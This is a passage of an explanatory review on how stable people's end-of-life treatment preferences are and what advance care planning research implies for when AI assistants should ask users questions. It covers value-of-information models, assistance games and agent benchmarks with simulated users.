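An advance directive is a document that records a person's treatment wishes in advance. *Advance Care Planning* (Carr and Luth, 2017) describes its two usual parts: a living will, which states the treatments the person would want, and a durable power of attorney for health care, which names someone to decide for them. Doctors call this person a surrogate or proxy. Advance care planning is the wider process of thinking about these wishes, discussing them with family and doctors, and writing them down.

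A living will is an extreme case of asking people in advance what they want. People often complete one while healthy, without knowing which illness they will have or what the treatments feel like. It takes effect only once they can no longer correct it.

### Asking the same patients again

Researchers can rarely check a living will against what the patient would choose at the end, because by then the patient often can't answer. Most instead measure whether wishes change, by repeating the question some months later or after a change in health. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, analysed 39 such studies of older people, 34 of which followed the same people over time. Only three of those 34 relied mainly on in-depth interviews, so researchers know much more about how often wishes change than about why.

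Early evidence suggested that people's treatment preferences were mostly stable. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 articles with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Decisions to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than decisions to receive one. People who had more education or had taken part in advance care planning also changed their preferences less. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), a cohort of 85 people in Granada considered six imagined illnesses, and 86% had not changed their preferences 18 months later.

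The highest figures come from the Netherlands. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*, spent six years following more than 5,700 people who had an advance directive. Every 18 months they asked whether anything important had happened, such as an illness or a death in the family, and if so, whether it had changed the person's wishes. About 97% said their wishes had stayed the same or grown stronger.

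However, these people reported whether their wishes had changed instead of answering the original question again, and someone whose views shift slowly may not notice. In the larger of the two groups, only 1 to 2% said their wishes had changed, but 6 to 10% had altered their directive or written a new one. Some of them may just have been updating their paperwork. People with directives are also unusual, since only 7% of Dutch people have one, and they have presumably thought harder about the subject than most.

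Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. They recommend that planning prepare patients and families to make decisions in real time, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier.

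### Why the two reviews disagree

The two reviews' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Auriemma and colleagues counted studies in which more than 70% of patients kept their preferences, while Murali and colleagues counted studies in which at least 50% changed them. A study in which 68% of patients kept their preferences meets neither threshold.

Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019), in *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, found that 71 of 104 patients (68%) gave the same answer each time they were asked about their treatment preference. Their oncologists had estimated that they had six months or less to live. After an appointment about their latest scan, patients said whether they would prefer treatment that extended life as much as possible, even with more pain, or care that relieved pain as much as possible, even if they lived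 less long. Interviewers repeated the question every month for up to three months. Only 44 patients completed all three follow-ups, and those who dropped out counted as stable if they had not changed their answer by then, so the true percentage is probably lower.

Differences in how ill the patients were don't easily explain the disagreement. Murali and colleagues included only seriously ill patients, but Auriemma and colleagues had found that seriously ill patients were generally more stable than older people without a serious illness.

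The definition of change matters more. If a patient answers ten questions twice and changes one answer, researchers can count 90% of the preferences as stable or count the patient as someone who changed. Auriemma and colleagues accepted either way of counting. Murali and colleagues counted patients who changed at least once, and used the highest figure when a study gave several.

The same people's preferences can look stable or unstable depending on the form of the question. Etkind, Lovell and colleagues (2020), in *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, asked frail older people in London about six aims of care, such as living longer, staying independent and avoiding hospital. Up to three times in six months, participants rated each aim from 0 to 4 and named the most important one. Depending on the aim, 61 to 86% kept their ratings within one point, but 82% changed their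 most important aim at least once. Most people had rated five of the six aims as important, so a slight shift could put a different one first. The order matters because it settles the decision when a patient can't have everything.

The number of times researchers ask also affects the result. Suppose that every patient has a fixed wish, but gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time. That is the low end of the range that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial kidney cases. The proportion who appear to change at least once in n rounds is then

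1 − 0.9ⁿ − 0.1ⁿ,

which is 18% for two rounds, 34% for four and 52% for seven. Nobody in this example has changed their mind.

The studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed asked patients about their wishes between two and seven times. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the proportion of patients who changed their answers rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round, close to the 8 points per round between two and four rounds in the example. Longer studies did not find more change, although they gave gradual shifts in wishes more time to appear. Much of the result could therefore come from random inconsistency, or from wishes that really do rise and fall, since asking more often catches more of these changes. Murali and colleagues prefer the second explanation and mention a study that asked dying patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated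 with their health and emotions. They treat their analysis as exploratory because it covers so few studies.

One of the ten studies that found a lot of change followed 206 Dutch outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease, who stated their preferences four times in a year. About two-thirds changed their preferences at least once, yet the overall proportion willing to accept life-sustaining treatment stayed the same. Random mistakes on a single yes-or-no question could explain this only if patients answered wrongly about a quarter of the time. That seems high, although a lower error rate would be enough if a change on any of several questions counted. Some patients probably did change their minds, with about as many becoming willing to accept treatment as becoming unwilling.

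### What a changed answer can mean

A patient who asks for comfort care in January and life-prolonging care in March may have heard about a new treatment, be having a better week, or have misunderstood the question in January. A doctor should follow the new answer if the patient has heard about a new treatment, but in the other two cases should probably ask again before acting on it. Counts of changed answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

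Some evidence suggests that new knowledge contributes to changes in preference. Half of the patients in the study by Jabbarian and colleagues did not describe themselves as terminally ill. Within a month, 29% of them had switched preference, compared with 12.5% of the other patients, though this difference is based on only 20 switches. If most changes came from patients learning that their illness was incurable, more patients should move towards comfort care than away from it. *Design of, and enrollment in, the palliative care communication research initiative* reports that this is the usual pattern. But of the 20 patients who switched in the first month, nine moved one way and eleven the other, so learning about their prognosis is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

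Murali and colleagues also cite studies that link changes in patients' goals or preferences to hopelessness, depression and distress. These links don't show whether the earlier or the later answer was better. A patient may stop wanting treatment during a bout of depression, or may have wanted it in the first place only because they panicked after a bad scan.

A stable answer can also be a poor one. In *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)*, a clinician describes visiting a fit older woman who said she would never want to be on machines. When the clinician asked whether a temporary period on machines would be worth it if she would probably recover completely, she was no longer certain. She might have repeated her first answer every year and passed any test of stability. A more concrete question was enough to expose the problem while she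 was still healthy and at home, before any emergency.

Comparisons between imagined and actual illness are harder to interpret. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that most older patients would accept treatments such as resuscitation in their current state of health, but fewer would accept them in an imagined terminal illness or state of dependency. The two questions concern different conditions, and a patient can sensibly want resuscitation now and refuse it when close to death. The difference in answers therefore may not mean that people underestimate how much they will want treatment when they need it.

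### Directives with boxes already ticked

The form people use to record their wishes can change what they write. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly gave 132 patients with incurable chest diseases one of three real advance directives. All three offered the same choices, but one had the comfort-care options already ticked, another had the life-extending options ticked, and the third had nothing ticked. Patients could cross out any choice they didn't want. The table shows the results for the 94 patients whose completed forms the researchers analysed.

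| | Comfort care ticked | Nothing ticked | Life extension ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose comfort as the overall goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Refused a feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| Refused resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

The gap of 34 percentage points in the first row suggests that at least a third of these patients would have written down a different goal if they had been given a different form. The gap shrinks to 19 points if everyone who did not return a form is counted as not choosing comfort, a very cautious assumption.

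After the forms came back, a researcher phoned the patients, explained the ticked boxes, read out their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed a treatment choice, even though patients' answers had depended partly on how they were asked. Two months later, patients were about equally satisfied with their planning, whichever form they had received.

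Halpern and colleagues conclude that many patients may have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care and instead construct them when asked. All the patients answered in advance, so the trial can't show that they would have resisted a default better once in hospital. Patients face a default there too, because doctors usually try to extend life unless someone objects.

### The dispute over advance care planning

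Morrison, Meier and Arnold, three specialists in palliative care, argued in *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (2021) that advance care planning had failed. They cited reviews of the literature and five large trials with more than 15,000 participants in total. The trials found no meaningful effect on patients' quality of life, their use of health care, or whether their care matched their goals.

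They explain this by listing eight things that must all go right:

1. Patients can say what they value and which treatments would suit it in imagined situations.
2. Clinicians can draw this out.
3. Someone records it.
4. The directive or surrogate is available when the patient can no longer decide, and the patient's wishes haven't changed.
5. The surrogate decides as the patient would have done.
6. Clinicians read the document and discuss it with the surrogate.
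7. They honour the patient's wishes.
8. The health system provides the resources and care to carry them out.

If each of the eight steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all eight would succeed 43% of the time. Morrison and colleagues add that real decisions are uncertain and emotional, and depend on things like money and the burden on relatives, which change over time.

These trials are weaker evidence about the quality of early answers than they may seem. Only the first step and part of the fourth concern whether the patient's answer was right, so a trial could fail even if every patient had predicted their wishes perfectly. The trials also did not compare answers to the same question asked early and late. One of the five, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), tested the effect of default options in directives rather than whether planning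 helps.

A more direct objection is that an early answer can replace a later one. Morrison and colleagues report that some overwhelmed hospitals followed written directives during the COVID-19 pandemic instead of talking to patients or their surrogates. A hospital that does this may miss an answer it could still have obtained at the moment of choice.

In The Hastings Center's *The Death of Advance Care Planning is Greatly Exaggerated*, the philosopher Ben Sarbey defends planning but retells a case that critics have used against it. A patient had written in her directive that she would not want a breathing tube. When she developed pneumonia and would have died without one, her husband overrode the directive, and she agreed with his decision after she regained consciousness. Her later judgement is good evidence about her own case, but it's hard to know how common such cases are because nobody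 can ask patients who died without the tube whether they would have been glad to have had it.

Sarbey accepts that people judge real options better than imagined ones, but he argues that emergencies are stressful, that patients may be unconscious, and that surrogates who know the patient's wishes decide better and suffer less afterwards. Rebecca Sudore and other researchers who run trials of advance care planning likewise argue that it should prepare people and their care partners for communication and medical decisions, as UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint* reports.

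The best evidence for this reply comes from people on dialysis. Song, Manatunga and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis*, studied 426 patients, each paired with the surrogate who would decide for them. In some clinics, a trained staff member led each pair through a roughly hour-long conversation about the illness, their worries and the decisions that might come. In the others, patients received the usual written information, which took about ten minutes. Patients and surrogates then said separately what care the patient should have after a severe complication with little hope of recovery, and in advanced dementia.

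Two weeks later, 61% of the pairs in the conversation group gave matching answers to both, compared with 50% in the usual-care group. Patients also found the decisions slightly easier. Among 77 surrogates whose relative or friend later died, those who had been offered the conversation were somewhat less anxious, but not less depressed or traumatised. The trial shows that talking early helps someone else learn the patient's current wishes, but it doesn't show that those wishes would have stayed the same.

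The two sides make fairly similar recommendations. Morrison and colleagues mainly object to asking patients for treatment decisions years ahead. They would still ask people in advance to name a trusted surrogate, and would put more effort into helping the surrogate and the doctors when a decision arises.

### When nobody can ask later

For a patient with advanced dementia, waiting doesn't produce a better answer. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* explains that discussions often begin too late, when the patient can no longer understand the decisions or their consequences. Someone else then has to guess what the patient would want, so an early answer is useful if it is better than that guess.

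Surrogates' guesses about what patients want are often poor. Before the conversations in the dialysis trial, only about 40% of patients and their surrogates gave matching answers in both situations. An early wish can still be very useful to a family that would otherwise not know what the patient wanted, even if the wish has a one-in-three chance of changing.

Patients can also say how strictly others should follow their wishes. Some people with dementia prefer to state their wishes only verbally, to avoid limiting their proxy's decisions. They are planning for a "future unknown self", in the dementia tool's phrase, and letting the proxy respond to events is a reasonable way to deal with that uncertainty.

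### What applies to ordinary assistants

The rates of change in these studies are a poor guide to travel or shopping, because someone planning a trip to Savannah doesn't usually receive a new diagnosis or start to fear death between the first question and the booking. The trials' disappointing results don't transfer easily either, because many of the eight steps are much easier for software. An assistant can store a traveller's answer and find it again, and it doesn't need a relative to interpret it.

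Travellers can also usually answer later, so an assistant rarely has the strongest medical reason for asking early, but it has a similar one if they will be out of reach when a decision arises. Suppose their hotel cancels the booking while they are in the air, and only a few rooms are left nearby. Before they leave, the assistant could ask how much extra it may spend and whether it may book without them. Like naming a surrogate, this settles who decides without requiring the traveller to predict every choice.

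Preselected answers are a risk for assistants as well as for hospitals. If a form has "direct flights only" already ticked, a traveller may leave it ticked and later confirm it as their own preference. An assistant should leave such boxes empty and should not treat a quick confirmation as proof that the traveller has considered the alternatives.

If an assistant asks about seats before every flight, some travellers with settled tastes will look changeable because they occasionally give a wrong answer, so it shouldn't update their profiles after every different answer. It should apply one unusual answer only to that flight, and it can ask about the general preference if the change persists or the traveller gives a reason for it.

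Early questions can also prepare people for later ones. Participants in *What Do Older Adults with Frailty and Their Caregivers Want* wanted to hear the range of things that might happen so that they could decide better when the time came. An assistant could warn the two travellers at the start that a direct flight may leave too little money for a hotel by the river. They could then discuss it over dinner and decide once the assistant has found the prices.

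## Formal models of when an assistant should ask

A traveller's early answer may be worse than a late one, but an assistant must also consider how much trouble each question causes and how much work it would have to undo if the answer came late. In the 1960s, decision theorists developed a method for weighing the benefit of an answer against the trouble of getting it. The method does not cover when to ask, but it can with a few additions.

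### The value of an answer

Suppose an assistant has to book either a hotel by the river or one further out. The hotel the traveller wants is worth 10 points to them, and the other is worth nothing. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they want the river. If it books the riverside hotel without asking, it can expect 6 points. If it asks first and the answer is always correct, it gets 10. The answer is therefore worth 4 points, and the assistant should ask if the traveller would lose less than 4 points in time and annoyance. If the assistant were 95% sure, the answer would be worth only half a point.

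More generally, let b be the assistant's beliefs about what the person wants, and best(b) the average value of the best option given those beliefs. If the person gives answer y, the beliefs change to b_y. The value of information is then

VoI = Σ P(y) × best(b_y) − best(b),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers.

People sometimes answer incorrectly. If the traveller names the hotel they want only 80% of the time, the assistant should still follow the answer, but it can expect 8 points instead of 10, which is 2 more than it would expect without asking. If the traveller is right only 60% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss, because the assistant would do equally well without it.

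An answer is also worthless if it can't change what the assistant does. An assistant choosing between two hotels has no reason to ask about breakfast if both serve the same one, even if the traveller cares a great deal about it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of AI agents, applies this principle by scoring each missing fact on how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if the fact stays unknown. A program calculates the score, so nobody has to judge whether a question was good.

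### Waiting until a question matters

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire, Neel Alex and others, describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot makes the crust, waits for her to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A two-phase robot, which has to finish learning what she wants before it starts to bake, can't plan this way. Shah explained the paper's main results in an interview on the TalkRL podcast.

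Shah's other example is a household robot that tries to learn everything about its owner at once. It asks when they like to eat dinner, then what colour they would paint the house, and then where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. The answers all reveal something about the owner's reward function, but most of them will never affect what the robot does. A robot that plans its questions and actions together can postpone such questions until the answers are likely to matter.

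Asking questions only when they come up can greatly reduce the burden on the owner. Suppose there are 20 possible questions, each with a 5% chance of ever mattering, and answering each one lowers the owner's utility by half a point. Asking them all up front lowers it by 10 points. Asking each one only if it comes up lowers it by half a point on average, or by one point if interruptions double the burden of late questions.

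As in other assistance games, Alice would give the same answer at breakfast as in the evening, so the robot waits only because it can't reach her earlier. More recent models, such as the one by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, mostly keep this assumption. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) moves away from it by describing an assistant that learns about a person's biases as well as their wishes while helping them.

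Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, studied how a robot should choose its questions when each one takes up a human operator's attention. Their robot asks "action queries", which describe a situation, either the current one or one that may never happen, and ask what the operator would do in it. For each possible answer, the robot works out the plan it would then follow and uses what it would know after that answer to judge how much better this plan is than its present one. It averages these gains over the possible answers and asks the question with the highest average.

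They compared choosing questions by expected gain with asking about whichever situation leaves the robot most unsure what to do. They tested both methods on a simulated robot that had to find out which areas of a 441-square grid were good and which were bad. When only the next few steps mattered much, choosing by expected gain led to questions about squares near the start, and the other method did no better than picking questions at random. When the distant future mattered almost as much as the present, choosing by expected gain led to questions about the area where the robot would end up. At one setting in between, however, the other method produced better plans after four or five questions.

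Expected gain measures the value of an answer if the robot asks now and never again. Cohn and colleagues note that this ignores the option of waiting to ask, because finding the best sequence of questions would take too much computation. In their second test, a driving simulation, the car asks all its questions before it enters the road.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) let a car ask about a person's preferences while it drives. At each step, the car considers pairs of actions, such as speeding up or moving left, and calculates how much it would gain from learning which one the person prefers. It asks only if the gain passes a threshold, so this model does deal with when to ask. In simulation, the car drove better and asked fewer questions than when it asked at random or whenever it was unsure.

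Both models use the Boltzmann formula to allow for mistakes, but they keep β, the person's reliability, fixed regardless of when the assistant asks. An answer about changing lanes therefore counts the same whether the person gives it at home or while driving with a lorry closing in. If a traveller's answer about hotels gets better once the prices are on the screen, neither model includes this benefit of waiting to ask.

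### Early and late answers of different quality

A small model can include this. Suppose an assistant may have to choose a hotel for a stopover, and can ask about it either now or when the choice arises. Let

- p be the chance that the choice arises,
- V the value of getting it right,
- q₀ and q₁ the chances that an early and a late answer are correct,
- c₀ and c₁ the costs of asking early and late, and
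- w the work to redo after a late answer.

A wrong choice is worth nothing. The assistant pays for an early question whether or not the stopover happens, but pays for a late one only if it does. The two policies are therefore worth

early: p × q₀ × V − c₀

late: p × (q₁ × V − c₁ − w).

Suppose V = 10, p = 0.5, q₀ = 0.7, q₁ = 0.9, c₀ = 0.5 and c₁ = 1. Here c₁ is twice c₀ because a late question interrupts the traveller, whereas an early one can be asked together with others. Asking early is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 = 3. Asking late is worth 0.5 × (9 − 1) = 4 if there is nothing to redo (w = 0), and the two tie at 3 when w = 2. If early answers were as good as late ones (q₀ = 0.9), the two would tie at 4 with nothing to redo, and any rework would make asking early better. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from data.

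Rearranging the formulas shows what the decision depends on. Waiting is better when

(q₁ − q₀) × V + c₀/p > c₁ + w.

The left side has the gain in answer quality and the penalty for asking early, which is divided by p because the assistant may have to ask several early questions for each one that matters. The right side has the penalties for interrupting the traveller and redoing work. The table gives the value of w at which the two policies tie, with the other numbers as before.

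| Chance that the choice arises | Late answers better (70% early, 90% late) | Equally good (90% both times) | Late answers worse (90% early, 70% late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | Always ask early |
| 1 | 1.5 | Always ask early | Always ask early |

The top row illustrates Shah's point about the Martians. When a choice is unlikely to arise, waiting to ask is better even if late answers are somewhat worse. The bottom row is closer to the Savannah trip, where the travellers certainly need a hotel. In that case, the assistant has a reason to wait only if the late answer is better by enough to outweigh the interruption and the rework.

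Rework depends partly on the order in which the assistant does its tasks. The pie crust suits every filling, so if the assistant makes it first, a late answer about the filling wastes no work. If the assistant buys a non-refundable flight before asking about the hotel, w may be most of the price of the flight. An assistant that starts with the work common to all the likely answers loses less by waiting.

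The formulas leave out the option of not asking. If the assistant can guess the right hotel 60% of the time, guessing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, the same as asking early in the first example. Asking early would then gain nothing over guessing, even though 70% of the answers are correct.

The benchmark problem makes q₀ and q₁ hard to measure for real travellers. If researchers used the choice on the day as the benchmark, q₁ would be near 1, and waiting would nearly always be the best option under the model.

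### Provisional answers confirmed later

An assistant can also do both. It asks early, treats the answer as provisional, and checks it when the choice arises. It can then get on with the work in the meantime, and has to redo it only if the answer changes. If the check costs k, the answer changes with probability d, and each change causes R worth of rework, this policy is worth

p × (q₁ × V − k − d × R) − c₀.

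To compare it with simply asking late, suppose that an assistant with no early answer guesses wrong half the time and each wrong guess costs 4 points to put right. That gives an average w of 2, the point at which asking early and asking late were both worth 3. Now suppose a check costs 0.5, because "still happy with the river at $180?" is quicker to answer than an open question. Suppose also that it corrects two-thirds of the wrong early answers and leaves the right ones alone. Reliability then rises from 70% to 90%, with 20% of answers changing, and the policy is worth

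0.5 × (9 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 4) − 0.5 = 3.35.

On these assumptions, the provisional answer is better than both alternatives when R is between about 1.7 and 7.5. With less rework, the early question isn't worth asking. With more, the assistant should keep the early answer, because the rework needed to change it would outweigh the improvement.

The advantage depends on people reconsidering their choice when the assistant checks. Halpern and colleagues' patients hardly ever reconsidered when a researcher phoned them about their directives. If the check corrects only one in three wrong answers, the policy is worth 3.05, hardly more than asking early. If people always confirm the provisional choice, it is worth 2.75, and the assistant would do better not to check. A check should therefore show a real alternative next to the provisional choice, such as the hotel further out at its current price.

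The assistant may not need the early question, because it can guess and let the person correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that has this option. Before each step, REVOIR estimates the value of asking and the value of acting. The value of asking is the expected result after the answer, minus the person's effort in reading the question and replying. The value of acting is the expected result of acting now, plus whatever a correction would add, minus the effort of making the correction. REVOIR asks only if asking has the higher value.

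In the first hotel example, the assistant was 60% sure that the traveller wanted a riverside room. If it asks, it loses 1 point and gets 9. If it reserves a refundable riverside room and the traveller corrects every mistake, it gets 10 points, minus a deduction for the correction needed 40% of the time. Acting first is then better if each correction takes off less than 2.5 points. That is likely for a room with free cancellation, but not for one the traveller must pay for either way.

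Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on household tasks with simulated users. It satisfied 56 to 59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained for these tasks, which asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, where users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage.

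In this model, the person's wishes are fixed before the conversation starts, and the simulated user has a description of them throughout. A correction is useful because it comes only when the assistant has made a mistake, not because seeing a result helps people work out what they want. The experience of the students who looked at real flats suggests that seeing a result often does help people do this. The model could allow for this, since it lets the user's reply depend on what the assistant has just done, but the experiments did not test it.

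### Questions that people can answer

Some models treat certain answers as more reliable than others. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) consider a robot learning how fast to move its arm when reaching for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second could be right. To rule out as many speeds as possible, the robot would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Hardly anyone can tell these speeds apart, so the answer would be little better than chance.

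They show that a popular method for choosing questions, called volume removal, can't recognise this problem. The method gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options. In its place, they recommend choosing the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | what the person wants).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over everything they might want. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

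| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second? | 1 bit | About 1 bit | About 0 |
| 2 or 8 metres per second? | 1 bit | Near 0 for most people | Nearly 1 bit |
| The same room for $95 or $140? | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The last question is easy but has no value, because the assistant already knows the answer.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated users answering a robot's questions in four tasks. The simulated users gave 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers on average when the robot chose questions by information gain, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 when it used volume removal. Letting them answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. The researchers then asked real people 30 questions each, half chosen by each method, with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 working with a real robot arm. People found the information-gain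 questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Before the questions began, the researchers had participants rank the features of the task, described in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. They didn't test whether this general question improved the concrete answers that followed.

They also derived a rule for when to stop asking: if each question carries a penalty, the robot should stop once no remaining question offers enough information to outweigh it. The rule limits the number of questions but doesn't spread them out over a task, and the robot asks all of them before it uses what it has learned. In their model of the person, a question's difficulty depends only on its options, so two hotels are as easy to compare three weeks before a trip as at the front desk, unless someone changes the model.

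Information gain also differs from the value of information. If an assistant considers two hotels equally likely to be right, an answer that is correct 70% of the time provides 0.12 bits, and one that is correct 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, more than four times as much. But if choosing the right hotel earns 10 points, the first answer is worth 2 points and the second 4, only twice as much. An assistant that chose its questions by information gain would put too much weight on reliability and might ask a very easy question about something that hardly matters.

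Explaining a question can make the answer more reliable without delaying the question. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu had a robot ask about the features it was least sure of and explain which features to pay attention to. In a user study, the choice of questions and the explanations each helped the robot learn what people wanted, and the two worked better together. In the early-or-late model, a good explanation raises q₀, which weakens the case for waiting.

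### Preferences learned by acting

Simonson's pillow, which people can judge only after a night's sleep, is hard to fit into any of these models. Chan and colleagues studied that kind of situation with a version of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In each round, the person suggests an arm, and the robot plays that one or another. Only the person sees the reward, so the robot has to work out which arm is best from the person's suggestions.

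An assistant that treats a person's suggestions as settled preferences can keep giving them the worse option. Suppose a traveller knows that chain hotels give them a good night 60% of the time, and has never tried guesthouses, which would give them a good night 80% of the time. The traveller always asks for whatever has worked best so far. For one traveller in five, the first guesthouse will be a bad one, which leaves guesthouses with a record of zero out of one. That traveller will never ask for a guesthouse again, and an assistant that books whatever they request most often will keep them in chain hotels for life.

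Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can avoid this if the robot sometimes tries each arm itself, less and less often over time, and otherwise plays the arm the person has suggested most. This works as long as the person suggests the arm with the best record more often than any other. In simulations where the robot could either play or let the person play, it learned to try different arms first so that the person could find out what they liked, then watch what the person chose, and finally play that arm itself. People usually did better alone than with a robot that wrongly assumed they already knew their preferences.

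For an assistant that books many trips, this is a reason to ask again after a few stays, and perhaps to suggest a second guesthouse before the traveller gives up on them, but not to ask just before each booking. Answers in this model improve with experience, so someone who has stayed in ten guesthouses can answer equally well at the moment of choice or a month ahead. The model also assumes that asking has no downside, that the rewards of each arm never change, and that what people want doesn't vary with temporary states such as hunger.

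These experiments used simple computer programs in place of people. In a later review of the work, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks that people often discover their preferences by experiencing things. But he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting, and says it is not at all obvious how to build the idea into practical algorithms.

### A stopping rule for language models

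In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the original formula to assistants based on language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it generates possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities given each answer, and calculates how much better its final choice would be. This improvement is the question's value of information. The model then subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. If the highest result is above zero, it asks that question. Otherwise it acts.

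Under this rule, the assistant asks more questions when more is at stake. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing one of 100 animals, where a correct answer earned 1 point, and on diagnosing one of 15 diseases, where a correct answer earned 10. With the same penalty per question, the assistant kept asking for longer when diagnosing diseases. They also tested the rule on ambiguous shopping requests and on flights, where the assistant saw five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all tests, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives to each task.

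The rule did less well when the penalty for each question was higher. In the combined animal and disease test with one of the models, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. An assistant with the same fault would interrupt people too often when they least want it.

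Dong and colleagues assume that every question burdens the user equally and that the assistant takes only one final action. The assistant has nothing to do between questions and no later choice to save one for, so the rule determines how many questions to ask but not when. A real trip involves several purchases, and a question about the hotel may bother the traveler little on Sunday evening but a lot during a meeting.

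An assistant could extend the rule to timing by calculating each question's value twice. The first calculation would use the reliability of an answer given now and the burden of giving it. The second would use the reliability expected once the real options are on the screen, deduct for interruption and rework, and multiply the result by the chance that the choice arises. The assistant would then ask now, save the question or drop it, whichever was worth most. The hard part is predicting how reliable each answer would be. A language model that simulates a traveller's replies would also have to simulate the mistakes, including those people make only when they answer three weeks early.

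## Tests of AI agents with simulated users

Researchers can measure how much work a late answer wastes by restarting an AI agent repeatedly and giving it the same answer at a different point each time. This is hard to measure with people, because someone who plans the same trip twice remembers the first attempt. In most of these tests, the agent can question a simulated user, a program that stands in for a person and has the full task description.

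### How the tests hide information

The usual method is to take a task that agents can already do and remove something they need. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 such variants from three existing tests. In MCP-Atlas, agents use online tools; in TheAgentCompany, they do office work at a simulated firm; and in SWE-Bench Pro, they repair software. One office task asks for a payroll spreadsheet, and the altered version leaves out the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings.

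A language model chooses what to remove. It scores each detail 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly a wrong value would damage the result) and for guessability (how easily the agent could recover the right one), and ranks the details by

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The required name of the finished file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because no agent could guess it. The name of a file to read scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 if the agent might find it by listing the folder. Pu and colleagues then ran agents on each variant. The payroll agent could probably work out its job from a column headed "Total Earnings", so a missing detail doesn't always cause a failure.

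On MCP-Atlas, five models completed an average of 96% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. They completed 44% when information was missing, and 73% when information was missing but they could question a simulated user. In a separate trial of one model on the office tasks, the success rate was 30% when a detail was deleted and 19% when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that agents make confident assumptions when wording is vague, but may notice when a detail is missing. If so, a traveller who answers an early question with "somewhere nice" may mislead an assistant more than one who skips the question.

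### The same answer at five points

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used 84 of these variants to measure the effect of delay. They stopped the agent from asking questions and inserted the missing detail themselves as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and without ever supplying the detail. Three models attempted every variant three times under all seven conditions, and a fourth did so only on the MCP-Atlas variants, for a total of 6,048 runs.

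They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself to work that depends on it. If C(t) is the share of work already committed at time t, their bound on the value of information is

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

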